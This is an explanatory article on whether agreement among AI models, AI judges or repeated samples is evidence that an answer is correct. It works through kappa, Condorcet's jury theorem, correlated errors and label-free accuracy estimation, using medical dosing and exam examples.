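# Whether agreement between AI models shows that an answer is right, in medicine, education and other high-stakes fields

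## What does it mean to trust an answer because several models agree?

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to answer questions. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All of them make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so people put the same question to several models and see whether the answers match. The Researcher tool in Microsoft's Copilot assistant now automates this with a mode called Model Council, which runs a question through GPT and Claude at the same time and summarises where they agree, so that users can choose, in Microsoft's words, "with higher confidence". Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365): Researcher Council* (2026) presents the comparison as a help with "high-stakes decisions". Trust in agreement most needs checking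 in these decisions, because a person asking a specialist question in medicine, education or law often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and a bad one can hurt a patient, a student or a litigant.

Suppose an anaesthetist wants to know the largest safe dose of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, for a particular patient. She asks three chatbots, and all three answer 270 mg. Does she still need to work out the dose by hand, which takes time she doesn't have?

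*Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Suppan, Fubini and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2024 test in which ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini were asked for local anaesthetic doses for ten simulated patients. For one patient, ChatGPT and Copilot both gave 270 mg of lidocaine, and Gemini gave no figure. The reference dose was 40 mg. Across the ten patients, ChatGPT and Copilot gave the same dose four times. Three of those doses were far too high, and the fourth, 165 mg of ropivacaine, was exactly right. An overdose of these drugs can cause seizures and stop the circulation. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the error rates don't apply to today's chatbots, but an anaesthetist who sees two chatbots agree still can't tell from the agreement alone whether the dose is right.

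### Four things that go by the name of agreement

A model can give different answers when asked the same question several times, because it picks its words partly at random. Its self-consistency is the share of those answers that match the most common one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) computes this from 50 samples, so 45 identical answers give a self-consistency of 0.9.

A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 everyday questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, asking each question five times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra was the most self-consistent, with 93.6% of its answers matching its most common answer to the same question, but it was right on only 54.8% of the questions. Many of its errors were over-cautious, and it approved only 14.9% of the doses that the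 labelling rules prohibit. In all eight models, self-consistency exceeded accuracy by 25 to 40 percentage points.

A model that rarely repeats its answers can also be more accurate than one that repeats them more often. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses in patients with failing kidneys, repeating each prompt three times. Claude's three answers hardly ever matched one another (an average of 0.25 matching pairs out of a possible three), yet it scored 69.3% for concordance with the researchers' reference doses. Gemini was more consistent, with an average of 0.75 matching pairs, but scored 27.9%. Three cases are far too few to rank chatbots. Still, *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) also concluded that consistency and accuracy are separate properties on clinical questions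 in general. One possible reason is that a model that tends to choose the option in a certain position will be very consistent, whatever the question.

Cross-model agreement is the share of a panel of different models that give the same answer when each works alone. The hope is that models from different companies make different mistakes, so a shared answer is unlikely to be a shared mistake. This hope is less justified the more correlated the models' errors are, meaning the more often they miss the same questions beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Products with different brand names may also run on the same model. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) describes Microsoft as diversifying from OpenAI, which implies that it previously relied on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT and Copilot, which both gave 270 mg in 2024, were therefore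 quite possibly using closely related models.

In other systems, models read one another's answers. In Microsoft's Critique feature, Claude reviews a draft by ChatGPT. In the search company Perplexity's Model Council, three models answer and a further model reads their answers, resolves conflicts where it can and marks where they agreed, according to CIOL's *Perplexity’s Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*. Reading can help, since one model may have spotted something the others missed, but it also makes the final level of agreement unreliable as evidence. Suppose three models out of five answer B, the other two read their answers, and now all five answer B. Agreement has risen from 60% to 100%, but the final figure doesn't show whether the two switched because of a good argument or because they were outnumbered. Anyone who wants to use the share of models that agree as evidence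 has to record it before the models read one another's answers.

Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision Making* (2026) recommends a looser version, a "council" of prompted roles such as a skeptic, a citation checker and a final synthesiser. One model can play every role, so the exercise is closer to self-consistency than to a panel. The guidance sensibly warns that a council cannot force a model to give true answers, and it presents the benefit as a better process for reaching an answer.

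Agreement among judges is different again, because the models grade an answer they didn't produce. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted part of the user's last message in medical conversations, let four models reply, and had four models grade whether each reply showed appropriate uncertainty. On a sample of 50 replies, the judges gave credit to between 66% and 84%. The stricter of two independent clinicians, who graded the same replies without knowing which model wrote them, gave credit to 52%. Model judges can therefore agree with each other while all being too lenient.

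### Counting agreement

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. In this made-up example five models answer four multiple-choice questions.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Majority answer | Share agreeing | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | 5/5 | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | C | B | C | 4/5 | C |
| 3 | D | D | D | D | D | D | 5/5 | B |
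| 4 | B | B | A | C | D | B | 2/5 | A |

The majority answer is the one that the most models on the panel give, even if fewer than half give it, as in question 4. The reference answer is the one counted as correct. The majority answer matches it on questions 1 and 2, so the panel's accuracy by voting is 2 out of 4. Model 3, the best member of the panel, does better alone, with 3 out of 4.

Accuracy given agreement is the share of agreed answers that are right, counting only questions on which the panel reaches a stated level of agreement. At a threshold of four models out of five, questions 1, 2 and 3 qualify and two of the three answers are right, so accuracy is 67%. At unanimity, only questions 1 and 3 qualify, and accuracy drops to 50%. This four-question example isn't evidence about real panels, but it shows that a stricter threshold doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Each threshold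 also has a coverage, the share of questions that pass it, which is 75% at four out of five and 50% at unanimity. If the share of models agreeing matched the share of answers that were right at every level, so that answers with 80% agreement were right 80% of the time, agreement would be well calibrated and a user could read it as the probability that an answer is right.

Every model gives the same wrong answer to question 3, so no agreement threshold can catch the error. The panel's shared-error floor is the share of all questions on which this happens, here 25%. For a pair of models, the same-error rate is how often they pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models 1 and 2 are both wrong on questions 3 and 4 and choose the same letter both times, so their rate is 100%. Models 1 and 4 are both wrong on the same two questions but match on only one, so their rate is 50%.

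Farhat, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for the National Premedical Exam in India*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on a real exam. All three gave the same answer to 49 of 175 questions, and 29 of those answers were right, so accuracy given agreement was 59%. GPT-4 alone was right on 54.3% of the whole exam. Requiring all three to agree therefore gave accuracy about five points higher on the accepted answers, but left 72% of the questions without one. These 2023 models are far weaker than current ones, but the same calculation applies to any panel of models.

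### Reliability and validity

Studies often report agreement as kappa, which takes the share of items on which two raters agree, subtracts the share on which they would agree by chance, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. The correction matters when one rating is much more common than the others. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a case in which raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59, which implies that the raters would have agreed on about half the items by chance.

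That formula doesn't use the reference answer, so changing every entry in the last column of the table above would leave each agreement figure the same. Agreement therefore measures reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree, but not validity, which is whether they measure what they should. Five bathroom scales from the same faulty batch can agree closely and all give the wrong weight. Afrasyab makes the same distinction for AI judges, whose panel agreement "establishes reliability but not validity", because their errors are correlated.

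In a data-labelling study, *Clinical Intent Extraction*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) had three models from different companies read clinical notes and extract planned actions, such as a repeat blood test, along with when each should happen. The models agreed on the timing about 90% of the time, but when a person checked a sample of 300 records, 45% of the timings were right. All three models tended to fill in a time where the note gave none.

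Kappa is evidence of validity when one of the two raters is a trusted human. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI judges with a human consensus on how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis, and found kappas of 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. But even a high kappa does not guarantee validity. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested how often a judge's scores would show a difference between AI systems where none exists. For ratings on a scale, with most agreement measures, this risk was highest at levels of agreement that textbooks call "almost perfect", and it returned to normal only above 0.99. A plausible explanation is that a small, consistent bias towards one system barely lowers the agreement figure but skews every comparison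 in the same direction.

### Three things to do with agreement

The anaesthetist could use her three chatbots' answers in three ways. If they agree on 270 mg, she could take that as her working figure instead of relying on a single chatbot. She could look harder at cases where they disagree. Or, when they agree, she could draw up the drug without doing the calculation herself. Choosing an answer, flagging doubtful ones and clearing answers without review need different evidence, and support for one gets mistaken for support for another.

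Choosing an answer is the least demanding use of agreement. Someone has to pick an answer anyway, so the majority answer only has to be right more often than the best single model available. It can meet that standard even if both have poor accuracy.

Flagging disagreements works only if errors are more common where the models disagree. Apartsin and Aperstein measured this in a pipeline that accepted a label automatically when all three models agreed on its critical fields and sent the rest to a person. In the audit, the models' labels matched the human decision 88.4% of the time where the models had agreed and 60.4% where they had not. A reviewer with limited time should therefore use it on the disputed labels.

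Clearing answers is the demanding use of agreement, because nobody looks at them again. The pipeline accepted 2,613 labels on agreement, and a person audited 450 of them and changed 11.6%. That error rate is what matters here, not the gap between 88.4% and 60.4%. At the same rate, a person would change about 250 of the other 2,163 labels. This may be acceptable for a research dataset that states its measured accuracy, as this one does, but it would be unacceptable for drug doses. Even the 88.4% may overstate the models' accuracy, since the reviewer saw each label already filled in, and people tend to leave a plausible default unchanged.

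Flagging some answers for review also very easily turns into clearing the rest, unless the unflagged answers still get their usual check. A busy department that checks only the flagged cases has cleared all the others, even though its evidence supports only a ranking of which cases to check first.

The same drift is starting in education. *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025) used models to check whether automatically written multiple-choice questions had one clear answer. Two models, Phi-2 and Gemini, agreed on the answers at a kappa of 0.89, while human experts agreed with each other at 0.7. The study takes this as a sign that the questions were sound and that Gemini could replace human judges when the system generates questions in bulk. That may be right, but a teacher who relied on the two models would probably find fewer doubtful questions than a group of colleagues would, and some of the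 colleagues' doubts might be justified.

### What "correct" rests on

Every accuracy figure so far measures how often answers match a reference answer, and the basis for that reference varies greatly from field to field.

On an exam such as the Indian premedical test, the official key determines which answer counts as right. The key is public and definite, but it is sometimes wrong. Ding suspects that a minority of questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, are ambiguous or mislabelled, and cites one where the key lists B but all four models in the comparison chose D. The scoring counts this as an error shared by the models, but it could equally be an error in the key that their agreement has exposed.

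In most clinical work and in essay marking, the reference for a right answer is expert judgement. Where a written rule exists, experts can apply it almost identically. The two annotators of the paracetamol and ibuprofen questions worked from the printed drug labels and agreed on 222 of 230. Without such a rule, the reference is less reliable. In Afrasyab's study, the first clinician credited 52% of the replies, and the second, working independently, credited 70% of the same replies. Scores also depend on which reference is used. Hambrick and colleagues scored the chatbots' antibiotic doses against their own consensus from the literature and against Lexicomp, a common hospital drug reference. Claude scored 69.3% against the consensus and 27.7% against Lexicomp. Suppan and colleagues used a cautious set of rules that lowers the dose for age, organ failure and interacting drugs, and ChatGPT's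 rate of overdoses was 90%. Under the simpler rule that many clinicians use, based only on the patient's actual weight, the rate falls to 40%.

A patient's outcome would be the most direct test of a dose, but it is the hardest to get. It arrives late, and a patient can do well on a wrong dose or badly on a right one. For some drugs, a less direct test is to measure the drug's level in the blood, which 98% of the chatbots' responses in the antibiotic study recommended. None of the three dosing studies gave anyone a drug, so in all of them a "correct" dose means one that matches a rule or the judgment of a group of experts.

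## When is agreement good evidence that an answer is right?

Agreement supports an answer to the extent that models agree more often when they are right than when they are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the effect. Suppose model A has answered a question and model B then gives the same answer. The odds that A is right change like this:

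odds after the match = odds before × (how often B matches A when A is right ÷ how often B matches A when A is wrong)

If B matches A's right answers and A's wrong answers equally often, the fraction equals 1 and a match adds no evidence that A's answer is right. The formula doesn't include the overall rate of agreement, so even near-total agreement between two models can be weak evidence.

### Two pairs of models with the same accuracy

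If two models, A and B, are each right on 80% of four-option questions, an answer they agree on is 98% likely to be right, provided that their errors are independent and wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options. Errors are independent when a mistake by one model doesn't make a mistake by the other any more or less likely. When A is right, B matches it 80% of the time. When A is wrong, B matches it only 6.7% of the time, because B must also be wrong (a 20% chance) and pick the same wrong option (a one-in-three chance). A match is therefore 12 times as likely when A is right, which raises the odds that A is right from 4:1 to 48:1, or 98%.

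Agreement is weaker evidence if both models are still 80% accurate but their errors overlap. Suppose both are wrong on 12% of questions, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent, and when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time. B then matches A 90% of the time when A is right and 36% of the time when A is wrong. The ratio of these two rates drops from 12 to 2.5, so agreement raises the odds that the shared answer is right to only 10 to 1, or a 91% chance.

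| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 72 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 48 |
| One right, one wrong | 320 | 160 |
| Models agree | 653 | 792 |
| Agreed answer is right | 98% | 91% |

The pair with overlapping errors agrees on 79% of questions, compared with 65% for the independent pair, but about one in eleven of its agreed answers is wrong, compared with one in 49 for the independent pair. Someone who chose the pair with the higher agreement rate would get less reliable agreed answers. Testing each model's accuracy separately wouldn't help, because all four models score 80%.

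Agreement is weaker evidence when models more often err on the same questions, and when they more often choose the same wrong answer. If the models err together on 12% of questions but their answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, the agreed answer is right 95% of the time. If they err together on 4% of questions but choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it is right 96% of the time.

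The starting odds also matter. On hard questions that each model gets right only 30% of the time, agreement between two models with independent, evenly spread errors raises the chance of a right answer to just 36%, so the shared answer is still probably wrong. A user who applies a model's score on a general medical exam to a rare disease will start from odds that are too high and overestimate how much agreement raises them.

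Agreement can also be stronger evidence for one answer than for another. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter on the mathematics of voting, point out that one side of a yes-or-no question is usually easier to recognise as correct than the other. For example, two cautious models might be asked whether a patient may take another dose of a painkiller. Each might answer "no" 95% of the time when the dose is unsafe and 40% of the time when it is safe. If safe and unsafe doses are equally common and the models err independently in each case, a shared "yes" is right 99% of the time and a shared "no" only 85%. A single accuracy figure for all shared answers would hide this difference.

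### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking more than one voter is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' errors are independent. In the simplest version, every voter has the same chance of being right. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If every voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, a majority of five 94% and a majority of eleven 99%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where the bias shows more reliably as the number of tosses increases.

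Those percentages are averages over all the votes a group might produce, and a user has one particular vote in front of them. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula for that case. If each adviser is right with probability p, and the majority leads by d votes, the majority is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6. Only the margin matters, so an 8–6 split is exactly as strong evidence as a unanimous vote from a panel of two. By the same formula, about one in 140,000 14–0 votes would be wrong.

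That last figure does not hold for a panel of language models, because they do not meet the independence condition. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared panels of model judges with simulated independent judges and reported results that independent judges could not have produced.

Language models can share a mistake even when they run separately, because they learn from overlapping text and answer the same prompt. Their answers are therefore not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a tempting mistake" to think that voters who don't influence one another must be statistically independent. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lied convincingly, they are all likely to reach the wrong verdict.

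A defender of panels might fairly reply that two models run separately make independent errors on any one question. Their errors overlap across a whole test because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models always get the same two thirds of the questions right, and each has a 40% chance of being right on each remaining question, independently of the other. Each scores 80% overall, and both are wrong on 12% of questions, the same as the overlapping pair above.

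But the theorem then requires voters to be better than chance on every question, and on the hard third they aren't. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between the two conditions. Voters are usually competent when averaged over many cases, but their errors are then correlated. Looking at a single case may make their errors independent, but they may not be competent on that case. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer recorded by a security camera. Most jurors will convict, and adding jurors makes a wrongful conviction more likely.

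### What happens as the panel grows

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, under these circumstances, the majority of a very large panel is wrong on exactly those yes-or-no questions that a typical member is more likely to get wrong than right. In the example with the hard third, a huge panel would get that third wrong every time and score 67%, while any one model alone scores 80%.

Correlated errors don't always have this effect. Suppose the models are always right on half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the other half. They average 80% again, and any two of them are both wrong on 8% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Yet each model is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so a large enough panel gets everything right. A large panel's accuracy depends on whether there are questions that most of its members get wrong, and the average correlation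 doesn't show whether there are.

Question difficulty probably has a long tail. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models it with a bell curve, so some questions are always hard enough to mislead most of the panel. Any positive dependence between the models' errors therefore leaves some error, however large the panel. In that model, dependence can also change how many votes a panel should require before accepting an answer, if accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one aren't equally harmful. After calibration on votes from 28 language models across four tasks, the model predicted the losses on questions not used in the calibration.

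Copying has a similar threshold. In a model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter either copies an opinion leader or votes independently. A very large group is still almost certain to be right if the chance of copying stays below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the chance that an independent vote is right. If independent votes are right 80% of the time, that limit is 37.5%. Above the limit, the majority is almost certain to be wrong whenever the leader is wrong. A language model trained partly on another model's answers may behave like a voter who sometimes copies, though nobody would know its copying rate in advance.

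Many papers summarise correlation as an effective number of votes. *Odds Law* treats n models with an error correlation of r as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters, where r is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the models always err on the same questions. At r = 0.5, five models count as 1.7 voters, and adding more models never brings the count to two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the vote. When errors stay correlated, the share of correct votes keeps varying from question to question no matter how many models join.

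The effective number is a useful warning, but it describes how much the vote share varies and doesn't limit accuracy. In the example where the models are right 60% of the time on the harder half of the questions, the correlation is 0.25 and the formula caps the panel at four effective votes, yet a large panel answers every question correctly.

When a question has more than two options, a large group can find the right answer even if each voter is right less than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite an extension by List and Goodin in which this holds as long as each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any single wrong one. If each model gets a four-option question right 40% of the time and the errors split evenly, each wrong option gets 20% of the votes and the right answer wins. But if a popular misconception leads 77.5% of the errors to land on one option, that option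 gets 46.5% of the votes and wins.

### The shared-error floor in a larger panel

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) combines correlated errors and popular wrong answers in one formula. Each question has a hidden difficulty, which is the chance that any given model gets it right. This chance varies across questions, following a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The distribution's average is the models' accuracy, a, and its spread is set to reproduce the correlation between their errors, r. Given a question's difficulty, the models answer independently. A model that errs gives the common wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other model gives.

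All M models agree on a wrong answer only if all of them err and all of them pick the common one. The shared-error floor is therefore

s^M × the product, for j = 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), where k = 1/r − 1

The product is the chance that every model errs. For a = 0.8 and r = 0.5, k is 1, and the product for two models is 0.2/1 × 1.2/2 = 12%, the same as for the overlapping pair in the table. Setting s to 0.775 makes s² equal to 60%, which also matches that pair, so the floor is 12% × 60% = 7.2%. A third model multiplies the product by 2.2/3 and s² by another 0.775, which lowers the floor to 4.1%.

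| Models in the panel | All right | All wrong | Floor if s = 0.775 | Unanimous answer is right | Floor if s = 1 | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.0% | 12.0% | 7.2% | 91% | 12.0% | 86% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 8.8% | 4.1% | 94% | 8.8% | 88% |
| 5 | 61.3% | 5.9% | 1.65% | 97% | 5.9% | 91% |

When s is 0.775, adding models helps a great deal, because each one might make a different mistake and break the false consensus. When s is 1, every model that errs gives the same wrong answer, so the false consensus breaks only if at least one of the five is right. All five would then still agree on a wrong answer for at least 5.9% of questions, whereas five independent models with the same accuracy would all be wrong on only 0.03%.

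Coverage falls as the panel grows. At s = 0.775, two models agree on 79% of questions, while five are unanimous on only 63%.

The formula assumes that all models are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, but real panels mix strong and weak models. A shared error occurs only when every member is wrong, so the floor cannot exceed the best member's error rate. Adding one excellent model can therefore lower the floor more than adding several average ones.

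A more serious assumption is that s is the same for every question. Suppose instead that on 60% of questions, a shared misconception leads every model that errs to the same wrong answer, and that on the other 40% the wrong answers all differ. Two models that are both wrong still match 60% of the time, so the floor for a pair is still 7.2%. For five models, though, the floor is 60% of 5.9%, or 3.5%, more than twice what the formula gives. Someone who measured only pairs of models could not tell this case from one where s is constant. If the misconceptions also occur on the hardest questions, where all the models tend to fail, the floor is even higher.

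Medical questions could vary in this way. If a guideline changes after the models' training data ends, most of them may give the old recommendation, but if they make arithmetic mistakes, each would give a different number. Averaging s over both kinds of question would make unanimous answers to the guideline questions look more reliable than they are.

Assuming a single common wrong answer, as Liu does, can also make the predicted floor too high. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, the predicted floor was 41% and the measured floor was 14%. Liu's remedy is to measure the probability of each of several popular wrong answers, raise each probability to the power M, and replace s^M with the sum of the results. This corrects for tests where errors collect on two or three options, but it still applies the same set of probabilities to every question.

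Liu calls the formula "parameter-free", meaning that nothing in it was adjusted to fit the panel's results. It still needs reference answers, because nobody can measure accuracy, error correlation or s without knowing which answers are wrong. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled questions from the relevant field are enough. In a specialist field, labelling them may take expert time, so getting the same figures from the models' agreement alone would be convenient.

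### Why agreement alone cannot reveal accuracy

If one panel always answers yes-or-no questions correctly and another always answers them incorrectly, each panel will be unanimous on every question. Their agreement rates will be identical, so the rates can't show which panel is right.

The same problem affects panels that are less extreme. If every answer from every model were reversed, each pair of models would still agree on exactly the same questions, but a model that was right 90% of the time would now be right 10% of the time. It is quite possible for a panel to be always wrong on a narrow set of questions about a guideline that changed last month, although this would be absurd across general knowledge.

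Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because two experts who disagree can't both be entirely correct, whereas two who agree completely could have any score from 0 to 100%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact to build alarms that need no reference answers. In one example, GPT-4 and a set of human graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the better one or calling a tie. GPT-4 called three ties and the humans called ten. Using only such totals, Corrada-Emmanuel shows that the two graders can't both have been more than about 46% accurate on every type of verdict, whatever the right verdicts were. The alarm doesn't identify which grader fell short, and two graders who made the same mistakes throughout would never set it off.

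More data doesn't solve the problem, because there are still more unknowns than equations. Three models answering yes-or-no questions can produce eight patterns of votes. The shares of those patterns must add up to 100%, so the record provides only seven independent numbers, and therefore seven equations. A full description of the models has 15 unknowns: the share of questions whose right answer is "yes", seven numbers for how the models vote on those questions, and seven for how they vote on questions whose right answer is "no". *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) gives such equations for any panel, however correlated, but each possible correlation adds another unknown.

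### How some methods estimate accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians have long worked on this problem because doctors often have no certain answer to compare with. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate how often different observers made mistakes in patients' records when the patient's true response wasn't available. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, typically based on the majority. It estimates each observer's error rates against that guess, then revises the guess by giving more weight to observers who appear reliable. It repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

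The method makes up for the shortage of equations by assuming that, among questions with the same true answer, observers err independently of one another. For three models, this reduces the unknowns from 15 to seven, which equals the number of equations. The seven unknowns are two error rates for each model and the share of questions whose answer is "yes".

Platanios shows in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* that if several classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) make independent errors, their exact error rates can be calculated from how often they agree. As a simple example, suppose three models with independent errors answer yes-or-no questions. Models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of them, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two figures that involve model 1 and dividing by the third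 gives 0.64, which equals (2 × model 1's accuracy − 1)². The expression in brackets is therefore either +0.8 or −0.8, so model 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

The two solutions are milder versions of the always-right and always-wrong panels. Choosing 90% requires assuming that the models are mostly better than chance. That assumption is reasonable on familiar material but hard to justify on the questions where a user most needs to check the answer.

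Independence is the more dangerous assumption, because when it is violated, the method produces a figure that looks reliable but is wrong. Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and each pair is wrong together on 12%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so each pair agrees on 84% of questions (72% where both are right and 12% where both are wrong). From an agreement rate of 84% for all three pairs, the calculation gives an accuracy of 91%. This implies an error rate of 9% when the true rate is 20%, because the method counts shared mistakes as evidence of skill.

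Later methods replace some of these assumptions with others. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends the approach to large panels by analysing all pairs of models together. This works because, when errors are independent, the table of how the models' votes vary together has a simple mathematical pattern. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) uses the Hui-Walter method from epidemiology, which gains extra equations by testing several populations. For example, two hospitals, one where a disease is common and one where it is rare, would supply more information than a single hospital, provided that the models err at the same rates in both. The method still requires the models' errors to be independent.

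*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), a later paper with the same main title, adds logical rules. If a classifier labels something both a bird and a fish, we can tell without an answer key that at least one label is wrong. On four real data sets, the method's estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. This is good evidence that such methods can work when the classifiers differ enough. But the method assumes that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree, and its logical rules can't detect a mistake that every model makes consistently.

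Another option is to rank models without estimating how accurate each one is. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies when scores from AI judges are enough to do this. A judge that marks answers only as right or wrong can make many mistakes and still rank the models correctly, given unlimited data, so long as it does better than chance and makes each kind of mistake equally often for every model. With three or more grades, a correct ranking is no longer guaranteed, because the same scores can fit different patterns of judging error that imply different rankings. Adding more judges doesn't remove this ambiguity. A teacher who uses an AI judge to compare two essay-marking systems on a five-point scale could therefore get the order wrong, even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

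Methods like Dawid and Skene's estimate which models are reliable and give their votes more weight. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this approach on four data sets by measuring the gap between a panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had with independent errors. Dawid and Skene's method and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the true labels. Weighting can help when a model dissents from a wrong majority, but not when every model gives the same wrong answer.

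## How often do different models make the same mistake, and why?

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two leaderboards that publish each model's answers. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions, and the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the chance rate.

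The overlapping pair in the previous section also chose the same wrong option in 60% of its joint errors, which is typical. Some pairs match much more often. Two of Meta's Llama models, one probably built from the other, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of their joint errors on HELM. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models. A panel that included both would count nearly the same answers twice, and only comparing their errors would reveal this.

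Kim and colleagues used a regression to see which pairs of models overlap most in their errors. Their regression estimates how the same-error rate varies with one feature of a pair when the other features stay the same.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing in common | 40% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
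| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

The first row matters most for choosing a panel. On Hugging Face, two models from different companies and with different architectures still give the same wrong answer to 40% of the questions they both get wrong, about three times the chance level. Avoiding models from the same company removes only a small part of the overlap. Accuracy has a bigger effect on HELM, where two models that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy match on about 74% of their joint errors. In a smaller experiment with résumé scores, more accurate pairs also had more strongly correlated errors.

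### When a model's answers replace the answer key

Expert marking is expensive, so developers sometimes score one model against another model's answers. Shared mistakes then distort the scores. In this made-up example, the judge model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. When the judge and a model being scored are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
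|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge is right | 540 | 760 |
| Right, but the judge is wrong | 60 | 140 |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 84 | 36 |
| True accuracy | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 62.4% | 79.6% |

The weaker model's score rises because it gets credit for 84 mistakes it shares with the judge and loses credit for only 60 right answers. The stronger model's score falls because it loses credit for 140 right answers and gets credit for only 36 shared mistakes. As a result, the measured gap between the two models is 17 points, while the true gap is 30.

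Kim and colleagues found that, on both leaderboards, judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. A hospital that compared chatbots by how often they matched a leading model would therefore underrate any chatbot more accurate than that model.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias when AI judges use their own knowledge to mark free-text answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen 41%. Across nine judges, models that resembled the judge received higher marks even after an adjustment for their accuracy.

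### How CAPA measures similarity

A same-error rate doesn't measure how often two models are wrong together, and overall agreement can be high simply because both models are usually right. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to address both problems.

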